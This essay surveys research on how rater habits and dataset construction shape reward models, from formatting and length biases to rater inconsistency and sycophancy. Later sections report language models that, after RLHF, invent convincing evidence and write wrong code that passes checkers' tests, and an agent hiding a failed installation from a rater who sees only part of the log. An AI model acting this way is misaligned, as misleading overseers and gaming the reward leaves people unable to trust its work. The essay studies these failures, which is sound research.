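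The original documents in those five cases were short forms sending a case back for reconsideration by consent. They contained no facts, and the model had invented a standard story. Four of the five had the positive outcome label. Forms of this kind nearly always had the same outcome, so the invented story became a sign of it, even without the model having access to the outcome. Checking the original documents for leaked outcomes would not have revealed the problem, because the story wasn't in them.

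Spangher and colleagues then removed the 2,639 of the group's 52,841 cases that had very short or consent-based source documents. Of the removed cases, 94% had the positive label. The AUC of the word-based classifier fell from 0.740 to 0.719, and the AUC of a language model trained on the full text fell from 0.784 to 0.782. The invented facts therefore explained only a small part of either score, but they helped the word-based classifier more, which could have distorted a comparison between the two.

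Even an accurate statement of facts can reveal a case's outcome if the writer already knew it. The researchers tested how well the tone and framing of the facts alone predicted who won. For trials, where a judge writes up the facts after reaching a decision, the AUC was 0.718 in one group of cases and 0.656 in another. For early motions to dismiss, where the facts come from the plaintiff's complaint, it was 0.573 and 0.538. A trial judge writing up the facts is in much the same position as a crowd worker who writes a sentence to fit a given label.

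### Do the older findings apply to current language models?

The models that Gururangan, Poliak, Geva and their colleagues tested were small by today's standards and had learned the task from the dataset's own labelled examples. A current language model usually answers from a prompt instead. Unless its training data included SNLI, which is possible because the dataset is public, nothing in particular would lead it to associate "sleeping" with contradiction. The 2018 accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a current model reasons from a premise. Ovcharov's masking experiment is more relevant to current models, but it doesn't show that they learn annotators' habits, because a model that finds a court's name in a document is reading the answer from the text.

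The older studies' findings about datasets still hold, and some newer benchmarks are worse. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) measured how well six surface features, including word count, predict the label. The AUC was 0.591 for SNLI and 0.641 for MultiNLI. It was 0.821 for MedHallu, a 2025 test of whether models can spot invented medical answers. It was 0.973 for HaluEval QA, a similar test from 2023 in which the invented answers are much longer than the accurate ones. The six features miss most of the word cues in SNLI, so its AUC understates how well surface cues predict its labels. Leaks are not inevitable, though, as the AUC was only 0.509 for PIQA and 0.525 for BoolQ.

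Language models now write many of the examples that crowd workers used to write, and they have habits too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) gave language models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received and looked for the same kinds of cue in the models' output. In *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for detecting false statements by AI assistants that use software tools, 99.0% of the answers in one category of error ended with a question beginning "Would you like" before the dataset's makers repaired it. A single model that writes a whole dataset can repeat a phrase far more consistently than hundreds of workers would.

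The older results apply most directly to models that still learn from people's labels, such as reward models. But raters for reward models usually judge answers that a language model has written, so their habits in judging are the most likely to matter.

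## What do reward models learn from the way ratings are collected?

A rater's habits reach a reward model through which answers win, and training turns those choices into scores.

### From a choice to a score

In the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with score a beats an answer with score b with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 0.5, and a one-point lead gives 0.73. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives the usual penalty for one pair as −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the answer the rater chose.

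Suppose a rater chooses answer A, which is correct and laid out as a bulleted list, over answer B, which is wrong and written as a paragraph. A simplified reward model has only two adjustable numbers, the points it gives for being correct and the points it gives for a list, and both start at zero. Both answers then score 0, so P is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. Training raises each number in proportion to 1 − P, so with a step size of one, each rises to 0.5. Answer A now scores 1 and answer B still scores 0, which makes P 0.73 and the penalty 0.31. The next step adds only 0.27 to each number, because the model already gives the rater's choice a higher probability.

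Suppose a simple reward model adds up points using two adjustable numbers, one for correctness and one for using a list. If the correct answer in every training pair is also the one with a list, training can raise both numbers equally, even though the rater may have cared only about correctness. The model then gives a wrong answer in a list the same score as a correct answer in a paragraph. A real reward model has far more adjustable numbers and learns from many more pairs. Pairs in which the correct answer has no list would teach it to give more points for correctness than for lists, but a dataset may contain few of them.

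*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that only the difference between the two answers' scores matters. Anything that adds the same amount to both scores therefore cancels out. In the two-scanner example, the scanner alone could raise the predicted chance of disease. A rater's country or a prompt's style is the same for both answers, so it can affect which one is favoured only by changing how much some difference between them counts. For example, a reward model could learn to favour short answers to prompts written in slang if those prompts tend to come from people who like short answers.

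### Where the rating process can leave traces

Recruitment determines whose tastes the data contain. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a preference dataset from Meta. The researchers hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling company, which set pay at $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country. The raters worked in two waves, in April and May 2025 and in September and October. The median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, so some people's tastes count for much more than others'.

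Raters can also choose only among the answers they are offered. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found that they differed widely in whether they liked answers with traditional or secular values. But when a language model wrote four answers to an everyday prompt in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. To see how this affects training, the researchers had GPT-4o stand in for raters who always prefer the more traditional answer. After training on its choices among the answers in PRISM, another public dataset, a small language model gave the more traditional answer in 56% of comparisons with its original version. The figure was 81% when the choices were instead among answers that the researchers had requested to represent diverse values.

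*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows mathematically that, even with unlimited data, the best-fitting reward model depends on which language model wrote the answers. This is because a single score per answer can't always reproduce people's choices exactly. When it can't, the most common kinds of answer pair have the most influence on the fit.

The instructions raters receive may matter too. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), raters generally get detailed instructions on which styles or values to prioritise. Community Alignment's raters were instead asked to rely solely on their own opinions. The same people could plausibly produce different data under the two sets of instructions, but neither source tests this.

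The order in which answers appear is a less obvious case, because a reward model of this kind scores each answer separately and has no information about which one was on the left. If the interface shuffles the answers, raters' habit of picking the left one mostly acts as noise. Suppose raters would choose the better answer 90% of the time, but a fifth of all choices go to whichever answer is on the left. They then choose the better answer 82% of the time, and the score gap that best fits their choices shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5, but the better answer still scores higher. The model can learn this habit only if position correlates with something in the text, as it would if the interface always showed a new model's answer first.

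Fatigue and time pressure could do more damage, because they can push many raters the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that if stressful conditions persistently shift raters' choices in one direction, averaging over more ratings won't remove the shift. They present this as a hypothesis and propose a plan for testing it. They also note that preference datasets usually lack records of time on task, breaks and workload, and that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content rather than compare answers.

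### Four reasons why lists might win

If answers with bulleted lists win more often than answers without them, the raters may have read both answers, found the list easier to use, and formed a preference they would still hold later. Or they may habitually pick whichever answer looks tidier without reading to the end.

The reward model's preference for lists could also be an accident of the dataset. The raters may not care about lists, but the best of the language models that wrote the answers may have happened to use a lot of them. Finally, the reward model can overextend a weak pattern. Raters may like lists only slightly, or only for recipes, while the reward model gives extra points for a list even in a letter of condolence.

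These explanations call for different responses. A developer would want to keep a considered preference. More time or better instructions might reduce a quick habit, and a different mix of answers would remove the accident. Overextension can occur even if every rater was careful, so better ratings alone may not prevent it. A developer can't tell the four apart just by counting how often lists win.

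### Do raters agree with themselves?

One sign of a considered preference is that a person expresses it more than once. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated judgements in PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,400 people talked to 21 language models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. They found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs. The two percentages are compatible only if the most inconsistent raters had relatively few pairs each, so the 56% is based on little data for many raters.

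In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. The researchers judged that in 25 of these the rater probably had no real opinion. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 14, the researchers thought the rater had formed an opinion on the spot, based on what came to mind. One person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54, and may have found it balanced one time and evasive the other. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations and cover only cases selected for being inconsistent.

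Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Ratings of similar prompts differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (36%), and the median rater was inconsistent 37% of the time. But some of these prompts did differ in how harmful they were. For the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points.

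The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. A developer who treats inconsistency as random noise would therefore get a somewhat more permissive dataset. The consistent raters weren't necessarily right, since a person can apply a mistaken standard consistently.

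These results are weaker evidence about reward models than they may seem. Raters in both datasets scored answers on a scale, and a person who uses the scale inconsistently might still rank two answers the same way every time. PRISM's raters also saw up to four answers at once, so the same greeting could have looked better or worse depending on the other answers. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting the ratings would improve a reward model.

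### What reward models memorise

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied how rating data affect the reward model. They used 57,900 preference pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from English conversations in Community Alignment, rated by 770 people in India and the United States. In PRISM, several models answered a person's opening message, and the winning model wrote all the later answers. In Community Alignment, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote every answer.

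For each dataset, the researchers trained the same kind of reward model 25 times on different subsets. Each rater's data went into 20 of the subsets and stayed out of the other five. Keeping all of a person's choices together made each run a collector-disjoint split. The researchers could then calculate, for every pair,

counterfactual memorisation = average P when the pair was in training − average P when it was not

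where P is again the probability of the rater's actual choice. If a pair averages 0.95 in training and 0.93 when held out, the model could mostly work out the choice from other people's data, and memorisation is only 0.02. If the averages are 0.90 and 0.30, the model gets the pair right only after training on it, and memorisation is 0.60. High memorisation therefore marks choices that contradict what the model learned from everyone else.

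The researchers then looked for features that predicted these numbers. They described each answer with 84 measures of qualities such as length, emotion, politeness and flattery, and added what the datasets recorded about the raters and conversations. They used a small network to predict each pair's results from these features, and Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to measure how much each group of features contributed. The table gives the average size of the contributions, which are best compared within a column.

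| Group of features | PRISM, pairs in training | PRISM, held-out pairs | PRISM, memorisation | Community Alignment, memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | does not vary |
| Strength of preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Rater's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The identity of the answering model was the strongest predictor in PRISM on all three measures, although the reward model never received that model's name and could only infer it from the text. The reward model's scores also ranked the 21 models much as the raters did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85. When raters preferred an unpopular model's answer to a popular model's, the reward model was much more likely to misjudge the pair if it hadn't seen that pair in training.

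Length had more influence on held-out pairs than on training pairs. The reward models tended to favour longer and more complex answers for raters they hadn't trained on, and had to memorise the exceptions. In some of the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, the rater had chosen a very short answer, even a single word. The models also had to memorise many pairs in which the rater preferred a refusal to an answer that did what the user asked. Verhoeven and colleagues see this as overextension, because the models apply a rough rule to new pairs even though they have learned to set it aside for familiar ones.

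The result for strength of preference is harder to interpret. In PRISM, training used the gap between a rater's two scores, so some link between that gap and the model's performance was built in. In Community Alignment, raters only picked a favourite, so the researchers had to estimate strength of preference from prompts that several people had answered.

The study has other limits. Its reward models started from a small language model, with one billion parameters, and training adjusted only an added set of parameters, about 2% of the total. They predicted 63% of held-out choices in PRISM and 69% in Community Alignment, where guessing would get 50%. To study memorisation, the researchers trained for three passes through the data, although one pass gave better accuracy. A check with a three-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but it covered only PRISM and used fewer runs. The Shapley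 values explain the small network that predicts the reward model's performance. They show associations and can't establish what caused the reward model to score an answer as it did.

### A model's style or its quality?

The PRISM result doesn't by itself show that reward models learn a collection cue. Better language models write better answers, so a reward model that recognised good answers would also tend to favour the popular models. The 84 measures cover style much better than accuracy or usefulness, so the model's identity could be a proxy for qualities they miss. The reward models also did worse when both answers came from the same model. This would happen if they relied on identity, but two answers from one model are also likely to be closer in quality, which makes them harder to rank.

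A better test is to give the same answers to reward models with different training data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) did this with eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models trained on preference data associated with Tulu, a family of open language models, ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on a different collection, Skywork, did. Since both groups scored the same answers, the quality of the answers can't explain the difference. A Tulu model had written many of the answers in the Tulu data, so the reward models trained on it probably learned to score that style higher. The two collections also had different prompts and raters, and either could have contributed.

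Developers usually build a reward model by adapting an existing language model. In the same experiment, the reward models also gave slightly higher ranks to answers from the language model they were built from, or from its family. This bias appeared within each set of training data, so the reward models didn't learn it from the ratings. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also finds links between reward scores and the styles of particular model families, some of which are common in preference data.

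### The second recruitment wave

One model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment, so the reward models couldn't use model identity as a cue there. The raters' backgrounds became the second most important group of features for memorisation. Most of this effect came from raters with no education beyond secondary school. The reward models predicted these raters' choices poorly unless the choices had been in the training data.

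Verhoeven and colleagues found no clear difference between these raters and the others in their English or the topics they discussed. The main difference they found was when the raters joined. About 14% of the raters in the English subset had this level of education, and nearly all of them joined in the second wave, which was designed to recruit more people with less education. The researchers conclude that the reward models memorised a feature of how the dataset was built.

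I would treat that as a possibility, because education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely in these data.

People with less schooling may want different things from an AI model. Any small group with unusual tastes would show the same pattern, since a model trained mostly on other people would predict the group's choices badly and have to memorise them. The pattern could also come from something about the second wave, such as how the labelling company found people or explained the task. Comparing raters with the same education from both waves would help separate these explanations, but the first wave had very few raters with this little schooling.

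### How a small imbalance becomes a strong preference

Researchers can test formatting more directly, because they can add it to an answer or remove it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built 200 pairs of answers for each feature, identical except for that feature, and checked which version various reward models scored higher. One of these models, FsfairX, had been trained on a mixture of public preference datasets, so researchers can compare its choices with the imbalances in that mixture.

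| Feature | Share of winning answers with it | Share of losing answers with it | How often FsfairX favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.4% | 1.7% | 95.5% |
| List | 15.0% | 10.8% | 68.5% |
| Link | 2.2% | 1.9% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative opening | 5.6% | 5.2% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.4% | 15.9% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.5% | 0.6% | 15.0% |

The model's preference matched the direction of the imbalance in its training data for all six features, even where the imbalance was tiny. Zephyr, another model in the study, fits this pattern less well because it favoured exclamation marks 72% of the time, although they were slightly less common in the winning answers in its training data.

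Percentages like those in the last column can make a preference look stronger than it is, because they measure how often one version scores higher, not by how much. Suppose raters pick the answer with a certain feature 55% of the time, and a reward model learns that rate exactly. The best-fitting lead for that answer is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2 points. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one with the feature will still score higher every time. A figure of 95% can therefore reflect a weak preference that the model learned accurately. The harm comes later, when developers train a language model to raise its score and adding bold text is easier than improving the content.

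Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also trained a reward model on a large preference dataset after removing every pair that contained lists. The model favoured lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. The rate rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% at 0.7%. Adding 0.7% of similar pairs for bold text raised the model's preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

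This experiment is the clearest evidence that a rating pattern can cause a reward model's preference. The added pairs were few, but they gave a strong signal because the list always won, the answers differed in no other way, and no other pair in the data contradicted them. Real rating habits are less tidy. Still, the experiment suggests that a few prolific raters with a consistent habit could strongly affect the model's preference about a feature that the rest of the data hardly covers.

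### Jargon, flattery and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared how reward models and people judged the same pairs of answers. They studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to contain more of it, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, traces of rewriting were less likely to distinguish them. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

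Four reward models trained on the Skywork collection disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on structure, which people also liked. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and clearly positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

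The reward models were therefore not just copying what people think of such answers. But the people who judged these pairs weren't the ones whose choices had trained the models. Some of the preference for structure and jargon was already in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the answer with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when only one answer had it, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one did.

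Answers with jargon may win in ordinary data because knowledgeable answers often contain it. In the rewritten pairs, the jargon came with no extra knowledge, and people rated it lower while the reward models still scored it higher. The most likely explanation seems to be that the models overextended a weak pattern. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the researchers didn't retrain the models on data without the imbalance. Counting only which answer scored higher may also have inflated the +0.36, but that wouldn't explain why the models' scores and people's ratings went in opposite directions.

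The researchers then tried to repair the reward models with further training. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and trained the models to keep preferring the original winner. They mixed in ordinary examples to limit side effects. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

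The method probably explains the increases. In the new pairs, the feature always appeared in the losing answer, so the training data contained an artificial cue against the feature. This helped with jargon, which the models had overvalued, but did harm with structure, where the models had already agreed with people fairly well. Without an estimate of how much people value the feature, this kind of repair may replace one error with another.

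### Which rating cues do reward models learn?

The evidence is strongest for cues that researchers have changed or compared directly, and weakest for the conditions in which raters work.

| Possible cue | Do reward models learn it? | What would test it further |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting that wins in the ratings | Yes, adding a few pairs changed the model's preference | Adding pairs with a weaker, more realistic imbalance |
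| Style of the models that wrote the answers | Probably, since training data changed the ranking of the same answers | Retraining with each model winning equally often |
| Length and jargon | Probably, but quality often varies with them | Retraining after removing the imbalance |
| Recruitment wave | Possibly, but it overlaps with education | Recruiting similar people in both waves |
| Instructions | Plausible | Giving the same pairs to similar raters under different instructions |
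| Order of the answers | Plausible only if order is linked to the text | Recording and shuffling the positions |
| Fatigue and time pressure | Plausible | Recording working hours and repeating pairs early and late in a shift |

Most preference datasets don't contain the information these tests need. Verhoeven and colleagues chose PRISM and Community Alignment because both include detailed information about their raters. Ghafouri and colleagues note that more widely used datasets rarely include two ratings of the same answer by the same person.

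## When raters are mistaken, does a reward model learn their beliefs or the truth?

Suppose raters judge 1,000 preference pairs, each with one true answer and one false one. They choose the true answer in 900 pairs. In the other 100, only the false answer sounds confident, and the raters always choose it. A reward model that always scored the true answer higher would agree with 90% of the raters' choices. A second model that also learned to prefer the answer that sounds confident when the other doesn't would agree with 100%. Training therefore favours the second model, which has learned the raters' mistake. A test on new pairs from the same raters would favour it too, because the first model would again appear to be wrong 10% of the time.

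If the 100 errors were random, nothing in the answers would predict them. A model could memorise them during training, but on new pairs no model would agree with more than 90% of the raters' choices on average, and a model that had learned the truth would reach 90%.

Most real errors probably lie between these extremes. If confident false answers fool raters 30% of the time, the best-fitting reward model still scores the true answer higher, but by only 0.85 points, compared with 2.2 if raters erred 10% of the time. The ranking reverses only when raters err more than half the time. Smaller biases still affect the scores. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of a shift in raters' choices from 50% to 53%, which adds about 0.12 points to the favored answer's lead in the best-fitting model.

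### What is true and what a person would conclude

In the Alignment Research Center (ARC) report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue that even perfect labels may not be enough. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they can tell what happened.

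Two different reporters could do well in this training. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. They give the same answer whenever people judge correctly. But suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The predictor has to account for the screen to forecast the picture correctly, so the direct translator would report that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would report that it is still there.

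If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes. If they make no mistakes, the two reporters score the same, and the data can't determine which one training produces.

Developers could try to use harder cases to separate a truthful reporter from one that simulates a human viewer. A person could plan a trick that would fool other people watching the video, then label the video correctly. A reporter that simulated an ordinary viewer would fail on such cases. One that simulated a very careful viewer, who checks for every trick a human could think of, would pass, but it would still fail on tricks that no human could understand. AI assistants could help people understand more, but Christiano and colleagues argue that in the worst case there would still be tricks people couldn't understand.

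A reward model's score is similarly ambiguous when it could reflect either whether an answer is true or whether raters would believe it. In the second case, the score reflects what people already believe, much as a sepsis model's prediction can reflect what doctors already suspect. But this argument assumes that the model has the relevant knowledge. A small reward model that can't tell whether a medical claim is true has only the raters' beliefs to learn from.

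### Which of the two is easier to learn?

Training methods that favour simple solutions might produce the direct translator. It only has to interpret how the predictor represents a few concepts, such as the diamond, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues reply that the complexity of human reasoning is fixed, while translation becomes harder as the predictor grows larger and less like a human mind, so beyond some point simulating a human would be simpler. If a predictor represents the world as atoms, for example, even finding the people in a room could take a complicated calculation.

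The translator may also need less computation, since it can reuse work the predictor has already done. But if people can easily judge the training cases, simulating their judgement could take less computation than searching a huge predictor. Christiano and colleagues find this argument more promising than the one from simplicity, because a dataset of sufficiently hard cases might give the translator a lasting advantage. They leave open whether anyone could build such a dataset.

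Pretraining can help a reward model learn either the truth or the raters' beliefs. A language model trained on a large part of the internet has learned many facts, so a few labels might be enough to get it to use them. It has also learned what people tend to believe and which arguments persuade them, so it wouldn't have to learn from scratch how to simulate a human rater.

One proposal in ARC's later *ELK prize results* is meant to favour the honest reporter by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator would give the same answer whatever happened off camera. ARC's counterexample is a simulator that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the explanations a person would find possible.

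These counterexamples show only that a method could fail, because Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case. They find it plausible at first sight that ordinary training would produce an honest reporter. If training did favour honesty, a few labelling errors would do no harm, but the margin for error could be small. They estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to train the honest reporter, it could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The raters in the opening example made predictable errors 1,000 times as often.

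### Strong models with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a version of this question at OpenAI by replacing the mistaken human with a small language model. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They measured success as

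performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling model. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on a set of 22 language tasks when a model comparable to GPT-2 supplied the labels. Rewarding the student during training for confident predictions, even ones that contradicted its teacher's labels, raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student. Reward models did much worse, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

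The students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of the teachers' errors. When a reward model was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as it began to fit the teacher's errors. However, larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did.

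This is encouraging, but a small model's mistakes may be hard for a larger one to predict. Human mistakes could be easier to predict, because human writing is full of them. Burns and colleagues say that a model may avoid copying these mistakes more easily in their experiments than it will with human supervisors. The correct labels for the reward models were themselves human preferences, so the 10% figure measures how well a large model recovered people's choices from a small model's imperfect imitation of them. It doesn't show whether a reward model can recover facts from people who are wrong about them.

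*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extended the method to interactive tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, and found that strong models again outperformed their weak teachers.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on data from other sources. They used three preference datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each dataset, they trained a small model on half of the labels and had it relabel the other half. They trained a larger model, with about eight billion parameters, on these new labels, then tested it on new pairs from the same dataset and on the other two datasets in the same category.

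With ordinary training, the students were on average 1.01 percentage points below the ceiling on the dataset they had learned from and 6.37 points below it on the others. Testing on familiar data therefore missed most of the shortfall. But weak labels accounted for only 1.15 of the 6.37 points. The rest remained when the strong model learned from the dataset's original labels, so the difference between datasets caused most of the shortfall.

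The students also outperformed their teachers on unfamiliar data in 22 of 24 comparisons with ordinary training, according to the accuracies that Le and colleagues report, although the advantage was sometimes tiny. The datasets differ in their prompts, answers and rating methods, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. It also treats each dataset's labels as correct, so a student that had learned a mistake common to the raters of every dataset would do well on all of these tests.

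### Raters who prefer agreement

Sycophancy is a useful test of whether real raters make predictable mistakes, because researchers can check some of the claims that users make. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

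The researchers then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, a 2023 chatbot. This reward model had learned from both human and AI ratings. The researchers gave it replies to 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time, though this comparison is a little unfair because the agreeing reply was also more detailed. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

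People made similar mistakes. Crowd workers without internet access usually preferred replies that corrected a misconception and explained the correction over replies that agreed with it, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The workers weren't the users who held the false beliefs, so a wish to be told they were right can't explain their mistakes. They may not have known the answer. The replies that agreed were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts at each.

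Another result suggests that the reward model had information about the truth that its usual scores didn't fully reflect. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation, without retraining the model, using its scores to select replies produced more truthful ones. This resembles the situation Christiano and colleagues describe, although the request might also have made the model give higher scores to any reply that disagreed with the user.

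Agreeing with the user is often appropriate, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated cases by whether the user's claim was valid. They used an AI grader to classify claims and answers in three preference datasets. The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of a sample of 299 answers. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

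| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters don't broadly prefer flattery, and that their preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is right. Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares AI answers, is a clear exception, because its voters tend to prefer answers that agree with invalid moral claims. These voters judge replies to their own prompts, so they may be defending their own conduct. The raters for Community Alignment, another dataset, were taking part in a project about differing values. The two datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so we can't tell from the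 comparison which difference mattered.

A reward model could learn to reward agreement with users who are wrong even if the raters made no mistakes. If users in the training data are usually right, raters will usually be correct to prefer responses that agree with them, and the model may learn to reward agreement whether or not the user is right.

The same study gives experimental evidence that a rater's standards can produce sycophancy, though the rater was an AI model. The researchers wrote grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small Llama model on the resulting grades. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised these values. The researchers had picked values that were likely to have this effect. Values chosen at random raised sycophancy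 in some cases and lowered it in others.

### Learning to persuade the rater

Once a reward model has learned what persuades raters, training a language model to score higher on it can make the language model's false answers more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train a language model on a reward model's scores.

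In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. The researchers recruited 35 people with experience in reading and answering questions to check the answers, and gave them three minutes for each. They also recruited 10 students to check the programs, with ten minutes for each. Checkers were paid more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

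| Task and source of the training score | Change in approval, in points | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena ratings | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. After RLHF, the language model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the checkers wrote. The checkers spent at least as long on outputs produced after RLHF as on those produced before it, so they weren't being lazy.

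The researchers also trained models with a score based on whether their outputs were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. RLHF therefore doesn't inevitably produce misleading answers, and the problem was mainly the score used to train the other models.

That fault may not have come from raters' beliefs. The people who supplied the first set of reading ratings had no time limit, and a reward model can misjudge answers in ways its raters never did. The programming task had no learned reward model. Its score depended on the two simplest tests for each problem, which the researchers chose to imitate how people check code. Still, the trained models misled real people, so the errors in the scores must have overlapped with weaknesses in human judgment. The language models had only about seven billion parameters, and raters had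 only three minutes to check a passage of several thousand words. The percentages might be quite different for current models or for raters with better tools.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can reason perfectly and still reward a bad result if the evidence is incomplete. This is a growing problem for AI agents, which may run hundreds of commands and show the user only a short report.

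Suppose an agent tries to install some software and fails. If the error appears in the log, the rater values the result at −5. The agent can instead hide the error, which the rater would value at −6 if they knew. They see only an empty log. They think there is a 90% chance that the agent never tried to install the software, which is worth 0, and a 10% chance that it hid a failure. The expected value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6, so they prefer the empty log to the visible error. A reward model trained on such choices learns to score the hidden failure at −0.6, and more ratings won't correct it.

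Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this problem mathematically. They replace the true values in the Bradley–Terry model with the values a rater expects, given what they can see:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−β(E[value | view of A] − E[value | view of B]))

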